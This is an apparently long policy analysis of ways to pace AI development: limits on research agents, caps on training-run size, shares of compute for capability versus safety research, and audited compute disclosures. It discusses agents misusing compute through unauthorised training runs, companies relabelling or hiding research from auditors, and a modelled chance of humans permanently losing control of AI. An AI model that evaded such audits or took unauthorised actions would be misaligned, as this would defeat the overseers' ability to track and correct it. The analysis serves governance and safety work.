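The data cannot show which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which is one of the quantities they wanted to study. It also looks doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

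A limit on agents would slow research most when labour is scarce and hard to replace with compute, and labour becomes less scarce as AI improves. Suppose labour and compute are strict complements, and a company's agents produce 10,000 ideas a day when it has enough compute to test only 1,000. Cutting the agents' output to 2,000 ideas would barely slow the company, although it would have a poorer selection to choose from. If labour and compute are close substitutes, the limit would slow research at first, but the company could make up much of the loss by buying more compute.

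Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck, since Anthropic apparently got a doubling from extra labour without hitting it. This inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The dispute is confusing partly because "compute" has two meanings. Whitfill and Wu mean compute for experiments, while Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, means compute for running AI researchers and leaves experiments out. Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into research. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, so raising it is like adding AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks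 that AI can perform at all.

A self-sustaining acceleration requires both the ability and the number of AI researchers to grow fast enough. If their number grows but their ability stays fixed, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit overall progress. If their ability improves but their number stays fixed, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. In the model, total research capacity then cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. A company with 2,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to 20,000 researchers could never exceed the equivalent of 22,000.

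A limit on AI's share of tasks works like fixed ability. In Tadepalli's model, the most research capacity that human labour L can support when AI does a share α of the tasks, even with unlimited AI labour, is:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another, and the paper uses 0.61. With a 90% limit on tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what humans could do alone, compared with ten times for a 90% limit on output. At 50% it is about six times, compared with two. The task limit is looser because people can leave the automated tasks to AI and concentrate on the few that remain, while abundant AI work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. If tasks could not make up for one another at all, the 90% ceiling would fall to ten times. A regulator who wanted to slow research would therefore have to set a task limit far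 below 90%, or limit something else.

Tadepalli also estimates how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the rate of return on research effort to be above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% intervals are wide (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52). An acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

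If the central estimates are right, efficiency is a better target than capability. Cutting the return on efficiency research by about 7% would be enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, while the return on capability research would have to fall by about 70%. But the true margin could be far from 7%, and existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

The AI workforce would still grow under a fixed share of compute for agents, because better software lets each chip do more work every month. To hold the workforce constant, a regulator would have to keep shrinking the share. With efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the share would have to halve just as often, reaching a sixteenth of its original size after a year and a half. A limit on the number of copies would have a similar problem, since each copy could work faster.

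### Keeping humans accountable for research decisions

Some rules would let agents do as much of the work as the company likes but keep certain decisions for people. For example, a named employee might have to approve each large training run, or any change to how the company trains and tests its models, and answer for the result. This kind of narrow task limit slows research only when people take longer to decide than agents take to prepare the next decision.

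The time reviewers spend on each decision matters more than the number of signatures. Suppose 2,000 researchers each spend two hours a day reviewing experiments that agents propose. At 20 minutes per experiment, they can approve 12,000 a day. At one minute each, they can approve 240,000, which may be more than the company has the compute to run. An auditor can easily check that somebody signed, but would have to interview staff or test them on the details to find out whether they understood what they signed.

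Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, start from a red line that scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They note that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval, and recommend four safeguards for companies whose agents do much of their AI development:

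- Staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its systems, even after agents take over that work.
- The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
- It should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from automated research.
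- Its security should be strong enough to prevent insiders or outsiders from stealing its most important systems.

Detecting misuse and preventing theft make automated research safer, and telling the government creates a record, but a company could do all three while its research accelerated. The requirement that staff understand the agents' work could slow the research, if the company had to wait for them to catch up. That wait would get longer as agents produced more and harder work, so the requirement would have more effect in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

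The pressure to weaken the limit would grow at the same rate. A company could have agents summarise their own work for the reviewers, which saves time but makes the reviewers depend on the systems they are supposed to check. Someone with the power to act also has to be responsible for doing so. Nobody stopped the tests at OpenAI after the early warning in May, before the Hugging Face attack. A rule that made one person responsible for stopping them might have ended them weeks earlier, with almost no effect on the rest of the company's research.

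## Would a cap on the size or growth of training runs slow progress?

A company that obeyed a strict limit on its AI agents could still put everything it had learned into a much larger model. Limits on training runs apply at this point in the loop, when the company combines its latest methods with a large amount of compute. There are three main versions:

- **A fixed ceiling** bans any run above a set number of operations. It limits how much training compute can go into one model.
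- **A growth limit** lets the largest run get bigger every year, but only by a set factor. It limits how fast training compute rises. If runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year and the law allows only a doubling, the largest run is half its expected size after one year and an eighth after three.
- **A delay** holds up one run for some weeks. It changes when the company uses its training compute, but not how much it uses.

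Under all three, the company can keep running experiments, because most experiments use models far smaller than the one it sells. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If a ceiling had halved that share and OpenAI had moved the freed compute to experiments, it would have had about 6% more compute for them. At a research elasticity of 0.5, research would have gone about 3% faster.

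These limits therefore slow the loop only by delaying the next model or making it less capable, so it contributes less to research. How much they slow the loop depends on whether better methods can make up for a smaller run.

### How much compute do new methods need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to develop past improvements in pretraining. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers published a lot about their training.

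For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check that they work without training a whole model. These innovations may still need many chips at once. The hardware for ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, was about 600 times as fast as the hardware for the transformer.

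Barnett then simulated two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a developer may use in a given period and one on the hardware it may own. For each cap level, Barnett counted the innovations that had used less than the limit. About half would have been possible under a cap on operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a hardware cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. By comparison, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

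Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap on single training runs would be weaker still, because it would probably be far above the compute used to train GPT-2 and would apply to each run separately, while Barnett's totals include every run in a paper.

Barnett acknowledges most of the counts' weaknesses. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often later tests of the idea in a large model, so the true compute was higher. The catalogue also excludes secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so more innovations might be possible under a cap than the counts suggest. The study also gives every innovation the same weight. If the half that a cap ruled out had produced most of the efficiency gains,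 the cap would have slowed progress by much more than half.

Developing new methods is also taking more compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028. Barnett says caps at that level may slow progress, but that level is 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025. With the same growth, the median innovation would not need 10^25 operations until about 2030, or 10^26 until about 2033, so a cap near the 2025 frontier would not restrict typical experiments for years.

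Tests close to the size of a frontier model are the most likely exception. If research depends on these tests, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, a fixed ceiling could still make them less of a bottleneck, because a company could afford more full-size tests every year as chips got cheaper. Without a ceiling, frontier models keep growing and each full-size test gets more expensive.

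### What if compute grew more slowly?

The best argument for a growth limit comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and the paper forecasts how time horizons would change if that growth slowed.

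Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on A × C, where A is software efficiency and C is training compute. Software efficiency follows the growth law introduced earlier, with compute for experiments as the only research effort. In the long run, this gives:

growth of time horizon ∝ g_C + (λ/β) × g_E

If the growth rates of training compute (g_C) and compute for experiments (g_E) both halve, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

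Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, so that it grows eightfold in a year. Halving compute growth, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, would stretch the doubling time to eight months, and the time horizon would grow only about 2.8-fold in a year. Getting from one-day tasks to 16-day tasks, which takes four doublings, would then take 32 months instead of 16.

The delays are longer for later milestones. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

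To test the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, each doubling of compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. This was roughly true across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Also, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones.

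This is reasonable evidence that bigger runs predictably produce better AI models. It does not test the other half of the model, which describes how compute for experiments leads to better methods, and a cap on training runs does not affect that half.

The headline result therefore overstates what a growth limit on training runs would do. It assumes that all research and training compute slows together, but this limit would reduce only g_C. The table uses Chan and colleagues' estimates of λ and β, whose ratio is about 1.4.

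| What the rule does | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| No limit | 4 months |
| Halves the growth of the largest training run | about 5 months |
| Stops the largest training run from growing at all | about 7 months |
| Halves the growth of all research and training compute | 8 months |

With a ratio of 1, the middle two figures would be about 5.3 and 8 months. So in this model a fixed ceiling slows progress a lot without stopping it, and a growth limit has a modest effect.

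The larger problem is that the model excludes a takeoff driven by software alone. In the model, research depends only on compute for experiments, so better AI researchers cannot speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model applies only until such a takeoff begins, but pacing is mainly meant to deal with that kind of takeoff.

A ceiling on training runs looks less effective once the feedback from AI progress to software research is included. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, while software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as it does at the start of the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Training compute then supplies about 43% of the combined growth, so freezing the size of the largest run removes a large part of it. By the time software progress is ten times faster, training compute supplies only about 7%. A waiting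 period, by contrast, has more effect as the feedback loop speeds up.

METR's assessment of Anthropic also casts doubt on the idea that progress has to follow compute, because faster growth in training compute does not explain the company's recent speed-up. Tadepalli suspects that growth in compute for experiments accelerated instead. If so, the model linking progress to compute may still be roughly right, but a cap on training runs would limit the wrong kind of compute. If growth in experiment compute did not accelerate either, that model no longer describes the frontier.

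### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is a real example of the mildest of the three measures. The company moved the start from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay, and would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports an estimate of only two to three days, but that is for the delay to dangerous capabilities, so the two claims don't conflict.

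Amodei is talking about Anthropic's competitive position. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay to its next model uses up nearly half its lead. During those weeks the rival might have the best model on the market, and customers might switch.

If Anthropic's November training run is delayed by six weeks, its researchers can keep running experiments and improving existing models in November and December. The new run will use what they learn, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November. This makes up for much of the delay. The permanent loss is mainly the extra research the new model would have done in those six weeks. If research went about 6% slower for those weeks, Anthropic would lose two and a half days of progress.

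The two views seem compatible, since a delay can be expensive for the company and still have little effect on the loop. If every later delay had the same effect, ten of them would add up to less than a month.

The delay may still be worthwhile, even if it barely slows research, because a model that doesn't exist yet cannot be stolen. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure its servers before they hold the new weights. This benefit depends on how well the company uses the time, which is harder to measure than the date a run starts.

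According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. This could slow capability research more than the delay does. If those employees were 5% of the people doing capability research, and the elasticity of research progress with respect to labour were 0.5, moving them would set research back by about nine days over a year.

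Outsiders cannot easily tell how real such a delay is. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. An embedded evaluator could look at the original schedule. But if a law required every run to start six weeks late, companies would have a reason to plan their runs six weeks early.

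### Why compute thresholds wear out

Training compute is attractive to regulators because it is fairly easy to check. As Epoch AI notes, companies allocate it before training begins, auditors can examine it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. A run on tens of thousands of chips is also hard to hide. But the same number of operations produces more capability every year.

**Later stages of training.** A cap that covers only pretraining would miss the reinforcement learning that can follow it. When officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so it was a fair guide to what the model could do. Companies have since found that reinforcement learning on difficult problems improves reasoning with relatively little compute. OpenAI's o1, an early example, scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, compared with 48% for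 GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute, although some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. A cap on total training compute would include reinforcement learning but give every operation the same weight, however much it improved the model.

Companies can use existing models to reduce the compute needed to train a new one. In distillation, a company trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Rules usually count only the student's training run. If the cap applies to every model, the teacher's run is capped too, so distillation is mainly a loophole when the teacher was trained before the rule began. Models can also write training data or grade another model's answers. The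 EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but an executive order by President Biden, no longer in force, did not.

**Inference scaling.** A company can get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer on each question or by giving it tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. A cap on training cannot limit these methods, because they add nothing to the training total. They do use compute each time the model runs, so a rule about how companies run their models could limit them.

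**More efficient methods.** *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a run at the ceiling would be as good as one that takes 9 times as much compute today at the low end of that range, or 3,600 times as much at the high end. To hold capabilities steady, a regulator would have to cut the ceiling by the same factor every year.

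Automated research makes a ceiling on the size of training runs lose its effect faster, because the ceiling doesn't stop that research from finding more efficient methods. A ceiling set just before a fast takeoff could be out of date within months.

A cap gets harder to enforce as regulators lower it. At first they have to watch only the largest data centres. Later, developers might be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or a company might split one run across several clusters, each small enough to be legal. Barnett warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

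Barnett's own plan therefore combines a cap on training runs with other restrictions. It builds on a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a threshold, and restrict research that makes AI generally more capable or helps companies train across many sites. Companies could still run existing models and so keep most of their revenue. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would be needed to slow AI progress for more than a few months.

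Barnett suggests enforcing those restrictions partly by tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier and regularly interviewing them about their work. This would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, so the plan would have to start before research was fully automated or also cover how companies use those systems.

### Limiting results instead of compute

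A regulator could avoid some of this erosion by limiting how good pretraining gets. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for comparing companies. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. More efficient pretraining would not weaken this limit, because a company with better methods would reach the same perplexity with less compute.

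Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this lowers their perplexity per token, so comparing models on that measure would make Anthropic's seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would remove most of the difference.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test, but worry that companies would game it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones. A company could also train its models for something other than predicting the next token, which might not even count as cheating.

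Larsen and colleagues' most serious objection is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher through later stages of training alone. That system could then probably build smarter ones without breaking the limit. They still support the proposal, partly because companies could extend the standard it sets to other kinds of progress. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of better methods that companies have discovered but not yet used.

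A cap on the size of training runs is probably more useful as a backup than as the main limit. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development, with a separate cap on single runs in case the company evades the first. A company that hid some experiments from its auditors would still have trouble hiding a frontier training run, so the second cap would limit what it could gain from cheating. The post describes a six-month pause in training runs as unattractive by itself. The AI Futures Project's August options include no separate limit on the size of a run.

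## What happens when compute must move from capability research to other uses?

A limit on the total compute a company uses for capability research covers experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, so the company cannot get around it by moving chips from one to another. A ceiling on training runs alone does not restrict experiments. Under the total limit, the company keeps all its chips but must use more of them for other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

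### Minimum and maximum shares

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested minimum shares, for example 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capability research. The November proposal by Dean and Larsen sets a maximum of 15% for capability research and lets the company decide what to do with the rest. They illustrate the idea with a milder version:

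| Use of compute | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The table leaves out customer traffic that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen count this towards capability research, which brings the totals to 66% and 20%.

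They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay takeoff by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

Either rule would be a large change. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) collects estimates of how companies divide their compute now. OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic put in about 60% in 2025. Anthropic's financial filings imply that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so a 70% minimum would multiply their share by at least 2.6.

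Safety research would have to grow even more. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is roughly 4% of all its compute, so a 25% minimum would require about six times as much compute for safety work.

A minimum for customers works only if customers want the compute. Anthropic told investors that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably sell some of the extra at current prices. To sell the rest, it would have to cut prices. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model tokens is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. At that elasticity, a company would have to cut its price by almost a factor of 2.7 to sell 2.7 times as much,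 as in the table, and its revenue would barely rise. Demand may respond more to price in the long run.

Some chips may also be in the wrong place for other uses. Anthropic warns in its filing that its infrastructure could be poorly suited to its needs if they change, and a cluster designed for training may be an example. A maximum share for capability research is easier to meet in such cases, because a company can leave chips idle if it has no better use for them.

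### A tenfold cut in research compute

Suppose a company's research compute falls to a tenth of its previous level, with experiments, AI researchers and training runs all cut by the same proportion. The growth law gives an estimate of how much longer the company would need to move from one capability level to the next.

Let T be the compute the company uses for training each month and A its software efficiency. A month of training adds T × A to a running total, C, which measures the capability of its best model. Capability then grows at the rate:

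g = T × A / C

The slowdown follows in four steps:

1. The cut makes T ten times smaller but leaves C alone, because the company keeps the models it has already trained. Progress immediately becomes ten times slower.
2. Software keeps improving, so each remaining chip contributes more and progress partly recovers. It settles once capability grows at the same rate as software efficiency. Call the lasting slowdown N.
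3. Rearranging the equation gives C = T × A / g. When the slowed company reaches a given capability, its T is a tenth as large as it would have been and its g is 1/N as large, so its A must be 10/N times as high. It has made up for some of the missing compute with better software.
4. Better software makes the next improvement harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort (the whole top line of the growth law) by a factor m, and ideas get harder at rate b (the law's β), software improves m × (10/N)^b times more slowly. By step 2, this must equal N.

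Solving N = m × (10/N)^b for N gives:

N = (m × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

If ideas never got harder, b would be 0 and N would equal m. The company would need better software than before to reach the same capability, but improving the software would not make further research harder. If b is very large, N gets close to 10, because software hardly improves and capability depends almost entirely on compute.

For a numerical case, take the exponent of 0.45 for research compute in the Greenblatt formula that Tadepalli uses. If labour stays the same, a tenfold cut gives m = 10^0.45, or about 2.8. With Chan and colleagues' value of 1.01 for b:

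N = (2.8 × 10^1.01)^(1/2.01) ≈ 5.3

A stage that would have taken six months would take about 32 months. If AI did all the research and its labour also fell tenfold, the same formula would give m = 10, and N would be 10 for any value of b.

Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model give a median slowdown of about 6x, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x. In that model, experiment compute limits research during takeoff much more than labour does, so losing AI researchers adds little to the slowdown.

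Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. If software has improved quickly for a given increase in effort, ideas must be getting harder to find only slowly, so b is small and the cut slows progress less. The other important unknown is how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less. With the other inputs at their medians, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level when the cut happens. A cut two years before Automated Coder gives a median slowdown of about 5.

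To estimate the effect of a sudden tenfold cut in training compute, the modified model counts each month's training at that month's software efficiency. Earlier models of takeoff instead multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by its current software efficiency. Cutting that total tenfold would overestimate the slowdown, because it would erase training already done. Leaving the total unchanged would underestimate it, because each new algorithm would retroactively improve old training runs. The modified model avoids both errors but still treats all training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes start again from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than the model estimates.

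### A share of a growing total

The sixfold estimate compares two companies whose compute and labour stop growing at the moment of the cut. A rule about the share of compute that goes to capability research does not stop this growth. Reducing that share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the original amount after about 13 months.

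Gan gives a way to calculate the effect when compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, total compute doubles every six months, and research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. Takeoff ends when the company has done a fixed amount of research. If a rule divides the research share by k, takeoff lasts:

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √k) months

| Cut in the research share | Takeoff if compute keeps growing | Takeoff if compute stays fixed |
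|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 22 months | 25 months |
| 4.4 times (from 66% to 15%) | 27 months | 38 months |
| 10 times | 33 months | 57 months |

Under these assumptions, a 15% cap adds about nine months, which is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Gan's 18-month takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project. Nine months may also be a little low, since Gan's model has no separate term for the size of training runs, which a cap would also reduce.

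A regulator who wanted a longer delay could keep lowering the share of compute allowed for research as total compute grew, or cap the amount of research compute instead. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine a fixed share with a waiting period, because the share adds most of its delay early and the waiting period adds most of its delay late.

### Verified compute disclosures

None of these rules means much unless somebody can check how a company uses its chips. Lifland therefore proposes verified compute allocation disclosures as the first step towards pacing. Dean and Larsen describe how they would work:

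1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who ran it, on what type of chip, when and for how long. For research jobs, the log also includes the code and data, and links to any AI agent that started the job or that the job started. For jobs that run a finished model, it includes which model, how many tokens, and whether the results feed into training. It also keeps a transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not retain its data.
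2. The company converts the different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, and classifies each job as capability research or something else. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spares, chips that were down, and new racks not yet in use.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, likely errors and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.
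4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample takes little work and can catch large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the "other" category actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% were mislabelled, it would include one 45% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the project from a description the company wrote.

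A disclosure's main use is to make other commitments believable, since it does not slow anything by itself. A company can use it to show its competitors and the public that it has cut research compute, and Dean and Larsen hope this would lead companies to compete on caution. If Congress later required a cap, it could also build on a system that companies had already tested.

Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute allocation for one week in July. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of the company's AI research compute that week, so a limit on AI-driven research alone would have covered only about an eighth of the compute covered by a cap on all AI research. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures.

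### How a company could misreport

Lifland writes that an auditor must check that the compute it can see is used as the company claims, and make sure that there is no other compute it cannot see. The second task is harder because the company has to prove that no such compute exists.

A company could also have somebody else do the work, for example by buying AI-generated training data or paying a contractor to run its models on practice problems and return the graded results. Serving customers can have a similar effect if the company trains on their conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they save while serving customers. This could be a substantial disadvantage for a company that now improves its products that way.

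The simplest way around a limit on compute for capability research is to relabel the research. If a manager has used up the capability quota but has plenty of compute for safety, proposals will start to emphasise their safety benefits. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies mislabelling research and using outside compute, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception. They propose that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

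Some companies might still lie, and employees might hide work from their own executives. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. A chief executive personally worried about a false statement would have good reason to check the figures internally. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough without auditors if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors too.

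Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that more thorough auditing could hold error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is a judgement about a system that companies have not yet built.

An error that large matters more under a stricter cap. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%. By the formula for the tenfold cut, adjusted for the smaller reduction, research would then be about 2.3 times slower than without a cap, instead of 2.9 times. A company with a 5% cap could be using 11%, more than double its allowance. Tighter caps would slow research more if companies kept to them, but they need much more accurate auditing.

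### Safety research or capability research?

The hardest part of classifying compute use is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and also make the model a better research assistant. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could reveal deception, or show engineers why a training run is going badly. The company knows far more about these effects than a regulator does, but in many cases even the company may not know them until it has tried the method.

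Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should hold even after companies have adjusted or relabelled their work to avoid the restriction. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition, even when they disagree about how useful a particular project is.

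One very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability research, meets all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield would allow exceptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and people outside the companies can access the models. But they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. If the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development caused too many disputes, a regulator could drop them. Projects that use little compute hardly matter, however they are classified. That is reasonable for a rule about compute, but a clever idea that needs few chips to test would go uncounted.

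The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results from the compute they use to meet the safety minimum, or donate that compute to outside safety organisations, to try to avoid having to decide which research counts as safety work. A company could still use the compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

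Requiring companies to publish too much could make the safety research worse. The most useful experiments may involve a company's newest models and production code, which it will not want to reveal. If it has to publish everything, it may study older or simpler systems instead, and the results may not apply to the models people are worried about.

The project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if the company effectively used all of it for capability research. Companies would publish all results and all code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any capability progress. Once the system was producing useful safety research without much capability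 progress, the regulator could raise the minimum to 25%.

Publication discourages companies from using this compute for capability research, but any improvement they publish still speeds up both the company that found it and everyone else. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the 25% of compute for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% for capability research would. This doubles the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. By the same formula as before, starting from a 66% share, the slowdown falls from about 6.5 times to 3.9 times, so a small spillover from a large safety programme can undo much of the effect of a strict cap.

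The project considers another approach to be about as good. Companies would keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability insights in its main models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to that gain. This avoids the problems with publication but requires the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

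### Who should give up compute for safety research?

Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety does not by itself slow capability research, because a company could take that compute from what it uses to serve customers. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a 25% minimum when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The 25% figure is based on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. ptd admits that 205 is very late, since the AI Futures Model puts TED-AI at about 210, but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a useful precedent.

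Gan compares taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The calibration follows the AI Futures Project's example, in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending with humans permanently losing control of AI. If the compute comes from customers, the feedback loop does not slow and every capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but people also spend longer exposed to the dangers of each level.

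In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Customers give up compute at a constant rate, raising safety's share to 14.8% | 58% |
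| Customers give up compute mostly early in takeoff | 51% |
| Best tested rule that can also cut capability research | 50 to 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the early version of customer funding reduces it to 14%.

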